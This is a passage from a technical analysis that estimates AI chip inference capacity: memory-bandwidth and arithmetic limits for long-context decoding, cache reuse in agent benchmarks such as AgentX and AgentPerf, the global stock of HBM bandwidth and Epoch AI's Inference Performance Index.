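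Without the correction, the model overestimates throughput in the benchmark runs by a factor of five on average, although the error is smaller for runs with high throughput. The fit is least certain at long context lengths. InferenceX's fixed-length tests had at most 8,000 input tokens, so estimating throughput at 128,000 tokens requires a 16-fold extrapolation. The largest Kimi runs also used far fewer chips than a full rack.

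The 30% figure in particular may be too low for long contexts. It includes time spent sending data between chips, which the model does not count separately. Unlike cache reads, that traffic does not grow with the context. In the measurements by Recasens and colleagues described earlier, attention alone reached about 90% of peak bandwidth on a single chip.

A fitted model of this kind can be quite accurate near the conditions it was fitted to. For *SLIM*, Recasens and colleagues combined formulas for arithmetic and memory traffic with a few constants measured on the same machines. Their throughput predictions had an average error of 17.6% for models and output lengths not used in the fit. But they tested much smaller models on at most four GPUs, and they measured the constants themselves instead of inferring them from other people's runs.

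### The published totals

The next table gives Epoch AI's results for all 48,000 racks. The last two columns are separate calculations for one GB200 rack. They use the fitted values and leave out speculative decoding, which would raise the memory limit but not the arithmetic limit.

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens/s, all racks | Average per rack | Arithmetic limit | Memory limit at 35 tokens/s per user |
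|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 417,000 | 530,000 | 420,000 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 125,000 | 128,000 | 140,000 |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 10,400 | 9,100 | 28,000 |

From the first row to the last, the input grows by a factor of 16 and the output falls by a factor of 40. The two limits are close for the shorter inputs, but for the longest, the arithmetic limit allows only about a third as many tokens as the memory limit.

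### What limits the 128,000-token case

Epoch AI's article describes long requests as "more deeply memory-bound", but it also explains that longer inputs raise arithmetic requirements faster than memory requirements. The second statement fits the published total. The following calculation is this report's own.

Epoch AI treats each request as a single turn with no stored context, so the rack has to prefill all 128,000 input tokens. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion weights per token, with two operations per weight, so prefilling the prompt takes 8.2 quadrillion operations. This takes 11.4 milliseconds at the rack's 4-bit rate of 720 quadrillion operations per second.

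Attention takes longer. During prefill, each head compares keys of 192 numbers and adds up values of 128, in 64 heads and 61 layers, over an average of 64,000 earlier tokens:

$$2 \times (192 + 128) \times 64{,}000 \times 64 \times 61 \times 128{,}000 \approx 2.05 \times 10^{16}$$

At the 8-bit rate, these operations take 56.9 milliseconds. The two parts add up to 68 milliseconds at the peak rate, or 105 milliseconds at 65% efficiency. Each prefill leads to 1,000 output tokens, so prefill arithmetic alone limits the rack to

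$$\frac{1{,}000}{0.105\ \text{s}} \approx 9{,}500\ \text{tokens per second}$$

Decoding arithmetic lowers this to the 9,100 in the table.

Each output token requires reading a cache of 4.5 gigabytes. At 30% of its peak memory bandwidth, the rack reads 173 terabytes per second, enough for about 38,000 tokens per second. Accounting for the time to read the weights, the 5-millisecond delay and the required speed of 35 tokens per second per user lowers this to about 28,000 tokens per second, which is still three times the rack's arithmetic limit.

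Assuming the GB300 is faster than the GB200 only at 4 bits, prefill arithmetic gives about 470 million tokens per second for all the racks together, close to the published 500 million. Part of the difference may come from the keys' 64 positional numbers, which Epoch AI leaves out. Without them, the limit for a GB200 rack would be 11,400 tokens per second instead of 9,500.

The conclusion does not depend much on the fitted values. Bandwidth efficiency would have to fall from 30% to about 12% before memory bandwidth became the limit at 35 tokens per second per user. At that speed, the computation needed for prefill limits the rack to about 270 users, although its memory could hold the caches of 2,900.

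The half-billion figure therefore mainly measures how fast the racks can process new 128,000-token prompts. It is a reasonable estimate for a service whose users each upload a long document and ask one question about it.

### New input tokens per output token

In an agent's session, by contrast, most of the input is usually already cached from earlier calls. Prefix caching removes most of the prefill but none of the cache reads during decoding. The limiting resource therefore depends on both the context length and the number of new input tokens processed per output token.

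Let $\rho$ be that number, $\alpha$ the arithmetic time per new input token, $\delta$ the arithmetic time per output token and $\mu$ the time to read one request's cache. With a large batch and perfect overlap,

$$\text{throughput} = \frac{1}{\max(\rho\alpha + \delta,\ \mu)}, \qquad \rho^* = \frac{\mu - \delta}{\alpha}$$

Arithmetic limits throughput when $\rho$ is above $\rho^*$, and memory limits it when $\rho$ is below. For Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack at 128,000 tokens, $\alpha$ is about 1.4 microseconds, $\delta$ about 4.8 and $\mu$ about 26, so $\rho^*$ is about 15. The next table applies this to requests with 1,000 output tokens.

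| Share of the input already cached | New input tokens per output token | Arithmetic limit, tokens/s | Memory limit, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 128 | 9,100 | 38,000 |
| 75% | 32 | 21,000 | 38,000 |
| 90% | 13 | 43,000 | 38,000 |
| 95% | 6.4 | 70,000 | 38,000 |
| 99% | 1.3 | 149,000 | 38,000 |

Reusing three quarters of the context more than doubles throughput, but arithmetic is still the limit. Memory bandwidth becomes the limit at about 88% reuse, and further reuse doesn't help decoding.

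Other models have different thresholds. Llama-3-70B reads nine times as many bytes per token of context as Kimi K2.6. On eight H100s with the same efficiencies, memory bandwidth would limit throughput when there are fewer than about 55 new input tokens per output token.

Speculative decoding, by contrast, lowers the threshold $\rho^*$. If each pass over the cache yields three tokens, Kimi's memory bandwidth limit triples to about 115,000 tokens per second and $\rho^*$ falls below 3. Rejected drafts lower $\rho^*$ further, since checking them also takes arithmetic. A rack with good speculative decoding can therefore be limited by arithmetic even when 95% of the input comes from the cache. Llama-3-70B would still be limited by memory bandwidth, because its attention needs far less arithmetic per byte.

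### AgentX and observed cache hit rates

The best public evidence on how much context real agents reuse is AgentX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis added to InferenceX in August 2026. The company recorded its own employees' use of coding agents, collecting more than 8,000 sessions and 610 billion tokens, and published 393 sessions from Claude Code (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*).

The median request has about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. The median pause between calls is 3.84 seconds, mostly because the agent is running a tool. In 44% of sessions, the main agent starts subagents, which do part of the work in parallel and often begin with a fresh context.

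To keep the content private, the team replaced every block of 64 tokens with a code. Two requests that began with the same text still begin with the same codes, so the replay preserves how much of the cache each request can reuse. The benchmark fills the blocks with artificial text and sends the requests in their original order and with the same pauses. It sends a request only after the ones it depends on have finished, so faster systems complete more of each session. The number of simultaneous sessions determines the load.

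The headline figure is a cache hit rate above 95%, meaning that more than 95% of input tokens do not need prefill. Individual tests by Quilici and colleagues and by software developers show how much this depends on the system:

| System and load | Share of input from the cache |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300s, 384 sessions | 91% from HBM, 1.4% from host memory |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200s, 196 sessions | 73% from HBM, nearly 20% from host memory |
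| MiniMax M3 on GB200s, 32 sessions, cache split into four separate parts | 28.8% (96.0% was possible) |
| DeepSeek V4 with AMD's ATOM software, 48 sessions, before a fix | 5.6% |
| The same after the fix | 96.45% |

In the MiniMax test, each part of the system had its own cache. When a session came back to a different part than before, the system had to process the whole context again, so it prefilled 71% of the input instead of 4%, about 18 times as many tokens. AMD's software found most of the matching text but could not use it, because the software had already deleted some of the recent tokens that the model's sliding-window layers need.

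The B300 has 50% more HBM than the B200, but its server had room for nearly twice as many cached tokens, about 43 million compared with 22 million. The weights take up the same amount of space on both, so nearly all the additional memory is available for caches.

For a median AgentX request, the Kimi calculation gives almost equal times for arithmetic and cache reads. If 95% of the 142,000 input tokens are in the cache, 7,100 are new, or 16 per output token. A GB200 rack would then need about 14 milliseconds of arithmetic and 13 milliseconds of cache reads for the request. A difference of a few percentage points in the hit rate can change which resource is the limit. Arithmetic would take 20 milliseconds at a hit rate of 92% and clearly be the limit, but at 98% it would take 7 milliseconds and memory would be the limit.

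The coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded suggest a lower ratio. Their medians of 875 new tokens and 214 output tokens give about 4 new tokens per output token, well below the threshold of 15. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because a hit rate over all input tokens includes rare calls with many new tokens, such as a subagent's first request or the first call after a long break, while a median barely reflects them. Both calculations are rough, since they use medians where an exact calculation would need averages.

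Several features of AgentX affect its cache hit rates. According to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, every selected session has at least 20 requests, which favours long sessions with a lot of reuse. In the August version, the replay also shortened breaks to at most five minutes, the time for which Anthropic keeps a cache by default. Real users who take longer breaks would lose more of their cache. On the other hand, the benchmark starts each session with a unique marker, which prevents sessions from sharing the cache for common instructions as they can in real services.

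The users are also unusual because they work for one company and, according to Quilici and colleagues, are mostly heavy users of AI. The team could not see everything that Anthropic's servers add to a prompt, so the token counts are estimates. A draft model behaves differently on artificial text, so the benchmark sets the number of accepted draft tokens from tests on real programming tasks instead of measuring it.

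The software improvements may matter as much to throughput estimates as the hit rates. One change to how SGLang alternates between prefill and decoding raised output by 141% on the same kind of workload with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also raised the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Both waits are well above the limit of about 5 to 10 seconds that Quilici and colleagues give for interactive use. A throughput figure reported without the wait can therefore describe a service that few people would use.

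The rules have also changed since August. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* gives a default measurement time of 30 minutes instead of an hour, and the replay now shortens a pause only when the whole system is idle. Results from different versions may not be comparable.

### AgentPerf and agents per megawatt

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, measures something closer to serving capacity. Its AgentPerf benchmark, introduced in June in *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), originally measured how many coding agents a system could serve at once while meeting targets for speed and for the wait before the first token. The test added agents until the system missed either target. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the three pairs of targets were 20 tokens per second with a wait of at most 10 seconds, 60 tokens per second with at most 5 seconds, and 180 tokens per second with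 at most 3 seconds. At least 75% of requests had to reach the target speed, and 95% had to stay within the wait limit.

The agents in AgentPerf replay recorded work on public code repositories, with sessions of up to 200 turns. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* puts inputs at about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean of 27,000, less than a fifth of AgentX's median. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* gives a median output of about 150 tokens. Participants can tune their systems on 500 sample sessions, but the test sessions are secret.

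The main result was the number of agents per megawatt of electricity, a useful measure when power limits how many chips an operator can run. NVIDIA reports these figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro at the lowest speed:

| | GB300 rack | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 |
| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 |

At the lowest speed, the GB300 thus serves 24 times as many agents per megawatt and 41 times as many per chip. That speed is not entirely clear, because NVIDIA gives it as 30 tokens per second, while Artificial Analysis and a second NVIDIA post give 20.

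The gap is much larger than any difference in memory bandwidth. Quilici and colleagues found that the H200 falls behind with this model at high throughput because it has too little HBM. The weights leave little room for caches, which keeps batches small. Tuning probably contributed too, since Nvidia submitted the GB300 configuration while Artificial Analysis built the one for the H200. Artificial Analysis says the H200 may therefore have more room for improvement.

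These figures do not apply to models with larger caches. A GB300 rack with 57.5 agents per chip serves about 4,100 agents. At the benchmark's mean length of 27,000 tokens, DeepSeek V4 Pro stores about 0.13 gigabytes of cache per agent, so the caches fill less than 3% of the rack's HBM. Llama-3-70B would need about 8.8 gigabytes per agent, and 4,100 caches of that size would not fit in the rack's HBM.

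The megawatts also include only the power for the chips and their HBM, not for processors, networking or cooling, so a data centre with one megawatt of total power can serve fewer agents than estimated. Agents spend some of their time waiting for tools, so the number of agents is not the same as the number of requests in progress.

Artificial Analysis has since changed its main result to total tokens per second, at different speeds per user. The total counts input, including cached input, as well as output. Each request has 27,000 input tokens and typically a few hundred output tokens at most, so around 99% of the total is input. Anyone who compares the new figures with Epoch AI's output-token figures could be off by a factor of about 100.

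### What reuse does to the supply estimate

Epoch AI compares its supply estimates with a rough estimate of demand from software engineers, 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. The lower figure extrapolates from average token use at Meta. The higher one comes from reports that Apple lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which is a limit rather than an average. Epoch AI concludes that today's Blackwell chips would struggle to serve all this demand at 128,000 input tokens.

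Epoch AI makes different assumptions about cache reuse on the two sides of this comparison. It assumes that 80% of the input comes from the cache at a reduced price when it converts $300 into tokens, but that none does when it estimates supply.

Real coding agents have contexts of about 128,000 tokens, as in the longest case, but they add only about 4 to 16 new tokens per output token, similar to the 8 in the shortest case. With 8 new tokens per output token at 128,000 tokens of context, memory limits a rack to about 28,000 tokens per second without speculative decoding. If all 48,000 racks reached this rate, they would produce about 1.3 billion tokens per second, more than twice the published half billion. With speculative decoding, arithmetic would become the limit again, and the total might be 2 to 3 billion tokens per second if the overlap were good.

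Those totals fall within the range for demand, so a shortage is still possible, but it is much less certain than under the published figure. The totals also assume that the racks or attached storage can hold the contexts of all waiting users.

Epoch AI has since developed the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for reuse. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces the index as a way to compare chips by memory and communication as well as arithmetic. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once if each has 262,000 tokens in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, a much larger advantage than in peak arithmetic.

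The index rates Nvidia's next chip, the Vera Rubin VR200, at about 2.2 times the GB300, while Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt with DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX. Nvidia's figure is the largest gap anywhere on a curve of throughput against speed, and at very high speeds an older system can produce so little that almost any ratio is possible. The index compares single chips on one workload, so it is the better starting point for estimating total capacity.

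The index describes what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3 on GB300s, the measured throughput was about half the calculated figure.

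## Estimating the world's stock of memory bandwidth

Nvidia's 48,000 Blackwell racks have a combined memory bandwidth of about 28 million terabytes per second. In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated the world's total by adding up the HBM bandwidth of the AI chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had shipped since 2022. The total was about 70 million terabytes per second by the end of 2025, and it had grown by a factor of 4.1 per year. Epoch AI calls this total a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models.

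By these figures, the racks have 39% of the world's memory bandwidth, close to their 40% share of its arithmetic capacity. Both estimates use Epoch AI's chip sales data, so the match shows only that they are consistent with each other.

### From chip sales to bandwidth

If $N_{c,q}$ is the number of chips of type $c$ shipped in quarter $q$, and $\beta_c$ is the bandwidth of one such chip, then

$$\text{stock} = \sum_q \sum_c N_{c,q}\,\beta_c$$

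The bandwidth of most chips is public, but the number shipped usually isn't, so Epoch AI infers shipments from company finances and other evidence. It gives a median and a 90% interval for each estimate, then fits a log-normal distribution to them (a skewed bell curve with a long upper tail and no values below zero). To get a range for total bandwidth, it draws a chip count at random from each distribution, adds up the chips' bandwidth, and repeats this many times.

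Nvidia's Hopper generation is the hardest part of the stock to estimate because Nvidia's financial reports combine the H100 and the H200. The two chips have the same arithmetic rate, but the H200's newer memory delivers 4.8 terabytes per second instead of 3.35. Nvidia shipped about 791,000 of the two chips combined in the third quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Their total bandwidth would be 2.7 million terabytes per second if all were H100s and 3.8 million if all were H200s.

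Epoch AI assumes that the H200's share of Hopper shipments followed an S-curve, as is common when a new product replaces an old one. A logistic curve of this kind has the form

$$h(t) = \frac{h_{\max}}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

where $t_0$ is the time of the crossover, $k$ sets how fast the change happened, and $h_{\max}$ is the share at which it levelled off. Epoch AI draws many random combinations of the three and gives more weight to those that fit six data points:

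| Data point | Basis |
|---|---|
| H200s were about 5% of Hopper shipments in Q2 2024 | TrendForce, a market research firm, dated mass production to late in that quarter |
| About 25% in Q3 2024 | TrendForce described the share as still limited |
| About 55% in Q4 2024 | TrendForce expected the H200 to become Nvidia's main product |
| About 85% in Q1 2025 | TrendForce expected the H100 to phase out once existing orders were complete |
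| About 2 million H200s produced in total | A US export rule from January 2026, combined with press reports |
| About 4 million Hopper chips sold outside China by October 2025 | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang |

Epoch AI inferred the four percentages from verbal descriptions, and the six points aren't fully consistent. Epoch AI's median shipment estimates add up to 3.6 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2024. If Huang's total is right, only 0.4 million remain for the first ten months of 2025, and the percentages imply about 1 million H200s shipped. Press reports suggest 1.3 million shipped and another 0.7 million unsold.

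Treating 0.3 million chips as H200s instead of H100s adds about 0.4 million terabytes per second, less than 1% of the world total. The split between H100s and H200s has a large effect on estimates for 2024, but by the end of 2025 Blackwell chips had a larger effect on the total.

### The published interval and what the total omits

Epoch AI gives 90% intervals of 68 to 75 million terabytes per second for the total and 4.0 to 4.5 times a year for its growth. Several chips come in versions with different memory, and Epoch AI produced the intervals by varying which versions it assumed. The intervals therefore don't account for possible errors in the shipment numbers.

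According to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, the estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* puts the number of Trainium2 chips in use at the end of 2025 at 2 to 3 million, with a central estimate of 2.5 million. Each chip has about 2.9 terabytes per second of bandwidth, so half a million more or fewer would change the world total by 1.45 million terabytes per second. That is most of the gap between 70 million terabytes per second and the bottom of the published interval. For Hopper in the third quarter of 2024, the 90% interval runs from 676,000 to 930,000 chips. Independent errors in different quarters would partly cancel out, but a wrong assumption about prices would bias the estimates for many quarters in the same direction.

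The total also includes some shipped chips that aren't in use. Older chips wear out or get replaced, but removing all the chips in Epoch AI's data up to the end of 2023 would lower the total by less than 10%, since their combined bandwidth is about 6.6 million terabytes per second.

The delay between shipping and installation probably matters more, because the newest chips make up so much of the stock. The 1.5 million GB300 chips that Epoch AI counts by the end of 2025 have a combined bandwidth of 12 million terabytes per second, or 17% of the total. If half of them were not yet installed, the usable stock was 6 million terabytes per second lower.

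The estimate leaves out smaller makers such as Groq and Cerebras, whose chips use SRAM instead of HBM. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* objects that a Groq LPU counts as having no HBM bandwidth, even though its SRAM provides 150 terabytes per second. The objection is correct, but adding SRAM bandwidth to the total would overstate capacity for long-context decoding, because LPUs have too little memory to hold the caches. About 470,000 LPUs would match the estimated bandwidth of all the world's HBM, yet together they could hold only as much data as 17 or 18 GB200 racks.

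### Growth since 2022

The growth rate of 4.1 times a year is an average since 2022, and recent growth was slower. Multiplying Epoch AI's median shipments by each chip's bandwidth gives approximate totals for earlier dates:

| Chips shipped by the end of | Million TB/s | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.7 | |
| 2023 | 6.6 | 3.8 times |
| September 2024 | 22 | 5.0 times |
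| 2025 | 70 | 2.5 times |

The sum starts from zero in 2022, so growth in the first few quarters looks very fast. The 5.0 is also too high, because Epoch AI's sales data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024. Without those three companies, it would be about 3.9.

Growth of about 2.5 times a year agrees with more recent data on arithmetic capacity. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the arithmetic capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown at about that rate since 2024. If the bandwidth stock kept growing at the same rate, it would have been about 110 million terabytes per second in the middle of 2026 and would reach about 175 million at the end of the year. At 4.1 times a year, it would reach 287 million by then, so anyone who extends the estimate has to choose the rate carefully.

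Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. If most were the TPU v7, the latest widely sold version, these shipments added nearly 6 million terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, more than three times the world's total stock at the end of 2022.

### Bandwidth per H100-equivalent

Most estimates of AI hardware count H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate for dense 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. To convert such a total into bandwidth, one has to know how much bandwidth comes with each H100-equivalent:

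| Chip | Bandwidth, TB/s | 8-bit rate, trillion operations/s | H100-equivalents | TB/s per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2.0 | 624 | 0.32 | 6.5 |
| Nvidia H100 | 3.35 | 1,979 | 1 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 4.8 | 1,979 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia H20 | 4.0 | 296 | 0.15 | 27 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8.0 | 4,500 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 8.0 | 4,500 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 22 | 17,500 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
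| Google TPU v6e | 1.6 | 1,836 | 0.93 | 1.8 |
| Google TPU v7 | 7.4 | 4,614 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2.9 | 1,330 | 0.67 | 4.3 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 4.9 | 2,520 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| AMD MI300X | 5.3 | 2,615 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 3.2 | 1,530 | 0.77 | 4.1 |

The bandwidths of the H100, H200 and B200 are from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and Rubin's is from AI Central's *The Inference Stack* (2026). The H100-equivalents for the A100, H20, TPUs, Trainium2, MI300X and Ascend follow from Epoch AI's sales data. Most other entries are manufacturers' specifications, but the Ascend's bandwidth is an estimate. The versions of the B200 and B300 in Nvidia's racks do about a tenth more arithmetic with the same memory, which lowers the value in their last column to about 3.2.

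The last column is the H100's 8-bit rate divided by the chip's 8-bit ridge point, so a chip with a low ridge point has a high value. The value varies because a chip's arithmetic rate depends on the processor and the number formats it supports, while its bandwidth depends on the number and generation of its HBM stacks. Nvidia made the H200 by giving the H100 better memory, which raised the value by 43%. Rubin has 2.75 times Blackwell's bandwidth but nearly four times its 8-bit arithmetic rate, so its value is lower.

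The H20, Nvidia's export version, is the extreme case. Nvidia shipped about 274,000 H20s in the third quarter of 2024. Together they had only 5% as much arithmetic capacity as the H100s and H200s shipped that quarter, but about 37% as much bandwidth. Counting such chips in H100-equivalents therefore greatly understates how well they can decode long contexts.

The ratio also depends on using 8-bit arithmetic. Trainium3 has only slightly more bandwidth per operation than a B300 at 8 bits, but about 3.5 times as much as a GB300 at 4 bits, because the GB300 is much faster at 4 bits than at 8 and Trainium3 is not. *Собственный ИИ-ускоритель Amazon Trainium3 обошёл Nvidia по экономике генерации токенов* (2026), also from iXBT, reports a SemiAnalysis comparison of Trainium3 and the GB300. Trainium3 has about 60% of the GB300's bandwidth and 17% of its 4-bit arithmetic rate, and costs about 30% as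 much to own and run.

A token from Trainium3 would cost half as much as one from a GB300 if output depended only on memory bandwidth, and about 1.8 times as much if it depended only on 4-bit arithmetic speed. SemiAnalysis estimates that an operator selling GLM-5.3 tokens at the developer's list price would keep 73.5% of revenue as margin on Trainium3 and 53% on the GB300. Costs would then be 26.5% and 47% of revenue, a ratio of 0.56, close to the 0.5 predicted from bandwidth. The comparison covers one model at 135 tokens per second per user, with different serving software on the two chips. Trainium3 falls behind in some cases during prefill.

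Worldwide, memory bandwidth per H100-equivalent has fallen. At the end of 2022, when most of the stock was A100s, it was about 6 terabytes per second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the later stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which gives an average of at most 4.7 terabytes per second. The Blackwell racks' 40% share of arithmetic implies a larger stock, about 21 million, and an average of 3.3 terabytes per second. The lower average is probably closer for the end of 2025, since 15 million is a minimum.

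Epoch AI's shipment data imply that arithmetic grew about 4 times a year between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, and bandwidth about 3.4 times. Its headline growth rates, 4.1 times a year for bandwidth and 3.3 for arithmetic, seem to show the opposite, but they come from separate estimates and are not a good basis for comparing the two.

### The Inference Performance Index

Neither arithmetic nor bandwidth alone determines how many users a chip can serve. The Inference Performance Index, which Li introduced on 9 November 2026, instead counts simultaneous agent requests, each with 262,000 cached tokens and about 1,000 new ones. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, five properties of the hardware affect the result:

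- its arithmetic rate
- the capacity of its memory
- its memory bandwidth
- the speed of communication between chips
- its support for arithmetic with fewer bits

Because the index counts requests, the workload determines how much each chip property matters. For example, a faster processor adds little if the chip has already run out of memory. In a count of H100-equivalents, by contrast, a chip's contribution is proportional to its peak 8-bit rate and depends on nothing else.

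The GB300's eightfold advantage over the H200 is far larger than its lead in any single specification. It has about twice the HBM capacity, 1.7 times the memory bandwidth, and 2.3 to 2.5 times the 8-bit operations per second.

In a rough calculation for Kimi K2.6, each request at 262,000 tokens needs 9.2 gigabytes for an 8-bit cache. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of HBM, and after storing the 4-bit weights it has room for 68 such requests, or 8.5 per chip. A GB300 rack has room for about 2,200, or about 30 per chip. Each GB300 chip has only twice the memory of an H200 but can hold 3.6 times as many requests, because the rack spreads one copy of the weights across 72 chips rather than eight.

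The H200 does not support 4-bit arithmetic, so the operator may store the weights at 8 bits. They then take up 1,000 gigabytes, the H200 server has room for only 14 requests, and the GB300's advantage per chip rises to about 18-fold. The index's factor of eight lies between these two cases. Fast connections between the chips make it practical to share the weights across a whole rack.

The index's workload favours memory over arithmetic. With 1,000 new tokens after 262,000 stored ones, 99.6% of the input comes from the cache. In AgentX, the share was above 95%. Inc. Russia cites OpenRouter data in which cached prompts made up more than 85% of agents' tokens. On a service with a smaller cached share than the index assumes, prefill would take more of the chips' time, and their arithmetic rate would matter more.

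### Why capacity for agents grew faster than arithmetic

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to cumulative chip sales up to the second quarter of 2025 and up to the second quarter of 2026. Between those dates, capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6 times, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1, while peak 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. The interval reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each kind were sold, but doesn't cover the choice of workload or the quality of the software.

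Blackwell chips account for most of the gap. By the middle of 2026 they made up 50% of the world's peak arithmetic but about 73% of its agent capacity. These shares imply that a unit of peak arithmetic in a Blackwell chip counts about 2.7 times as much in the index as a unit in the average other chip. B300s and GB300s contributed about 47 points of the 73%, and B200s and GB200s contributed 26. Google's TPU v7 made up another 14% of agent capacity.

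Blackwell's bandwidth per operation is about the same as the H100's and lower than the H200's, so the gain must come mainly from larger memory, 4-bit arithmetic and the connections that let many chips work on one model. A sum of memory bandwidth would therefore miss much of the gain too.

Epoch AI expects growth to slow for two reasons. First, the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is below the stock's 4.6-fold growth. If sales keep growing at 3.3 times a year, the stock's growth will fall towards that rate. Second, the next generation of chips brings a smaller improvement. Rubin scores about 2.2 times as high as the GB300, whereas the GB300 scores eight times as high as the H200. Rubin has 2.75 times the bandwidth of a GB300 but the same 288 gigabytes of HBM, which may be why its score rises less than its bandwidth.

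### The supply of HBM

Limited supplies of HBM and advanced packaging constrained AI chip production in 2025. Advanced packaging is the step that mounts the processor and its HBM stacks on a common base. According to Epoch AI, AI chips used more than 90% of that year's HBM output, so their makers could get little more by outbidding other buyers. Demand exceeded supply, and HBM prices rose sharply in early 2026.

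Memory has also become the largest cost. Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, estimates each component's share of spending for chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon:

| Component | Q1 2024 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Processor dies | about 13% | about 13% |
| Other components | 15% | 9% |

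These four companies' spending on HBM rose from about $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025. This doesn't measure how much bandwidth they bought, because HBM makers charge for capacity as well as speed. For example, a GB300 has about 54% more HBM than a GB200 but the same bandwidth.

The bandwidth that a given supply of HBM provides depends on the generation of memory. For each gigabyte of HBM, an H100 reads about 42 gigabytes per second, a GB300 about 28 and a Rubin chip about 76. Even if the industry made only a fixed number of gigabytes, switching from GB300s to Rubin chips would multiply the bandwidth it ships by 2.75. A shortage of HBM therefore puts a stricter limit on how many long contexts the world's chips can hold than on how fast they can read them.

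Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, treat HBM as the limit on production through 2027. They convert projected HBM shipments for 2025 to 2027 into GB300-equivalent chips and conclude that this hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. They warn that data-centre construction could delay some of this hardware.

Shipments were still growing fast in 2026 despite the shortage. Broadcom's TPU shipments, measured in H100-equivalents, doubled between the second and third quarters. Agents' weekly token use on OpenRouter has also grown, rising 14-fold since early February 2026, according to figures Inc. Russia attributes to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenRouter. The firm links this growth to demand for HBM, because the chips have to keep agents' long contexts in memory.

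The evidence for 2027 is thinner. Inc. Russia reports that Micron expects shortages of memory and storage to worsen in 2027 and 2028, and customers to pay more than in 2026. Micron sells memory, so it benefits from such expectations. Its forecast also covers ordinary memory and storage. Manufacturers are prioritising HBM for data centres, so the shortage could affect PC buyers more than AI companies.

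## Estimating one laboratory's memory bandwidth and what it can serve

No AI laboratory publishes its memory bandwidth. However, OpenAI has published how much electrical power its data centres have, and figures are available for what OpenAI and Anthropic spend on cloud computing. Either number can be used to estimate how many chips a laboratory has, and multiplying that rough count by the specified bandwidth of each chip gives the total. It is harder to estimate how much text that bandwidth can produce, because the answer depends on the share used for research and on the dimensions of the models, which are secret.

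The whole estimate takes five steps:

| Step | Formula | Disclosed or well known | Guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to chips | $N_c = P\,w_c/p_c$ | OpenAI's total power $P$ | Share of the power $w_c$ that goes to chips of type $c$, and power per installed chip $p_c$ |
| Chips to bandwidth | $B = \sum_c N_c\,\beta_c$ | Bandwidth per chip $\beta_c$ | How many Hopper chips are H200s |
| Bandwidth for serving | $B_s = \sigma B$ | Anthropic's cost shares | Serving share $\sigma$ for most laboratories |
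| Running requests | $R = \dfrac{B_s}{B_1}\cdot\dfrac{\eta B_1(1/r - t_0) - W}{C}$ | Speed per user $r$, which anyone can measure | Weights $W$, cache per request $C$, bandwidth efficiency $\eta$, fixed delay per step $t_0$ |
| Output tokens per second | $rR$ | | |

In the fourth step, $B_1$ is the bandwidth of one system that holds its own copy of the weights, such as a GB200 rack. The fraction on the right is the speed ceiling derived earlier for one system, with the fixed delay subtracted from the time available for reading.

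If a laboratory's power is unknown, spending can replace it. With an annual spending rate $S$ and a price $v$ for renting one H100-equivalent for an hour, the laboratory has

$$H = \frac{S}{8{,}760\,v}$$

H100-equivalents, since a year has 8,760 hours.

### Epoch AI's estimates of chip use

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset launched in September, covers this calculation up to the figure in H100-equivalents. It estimates how much computing capacity five American developers use, regardless of who owns the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories get. As in its chip sales estimates, Epoch AI gives a median and a 90% interval for each developer.

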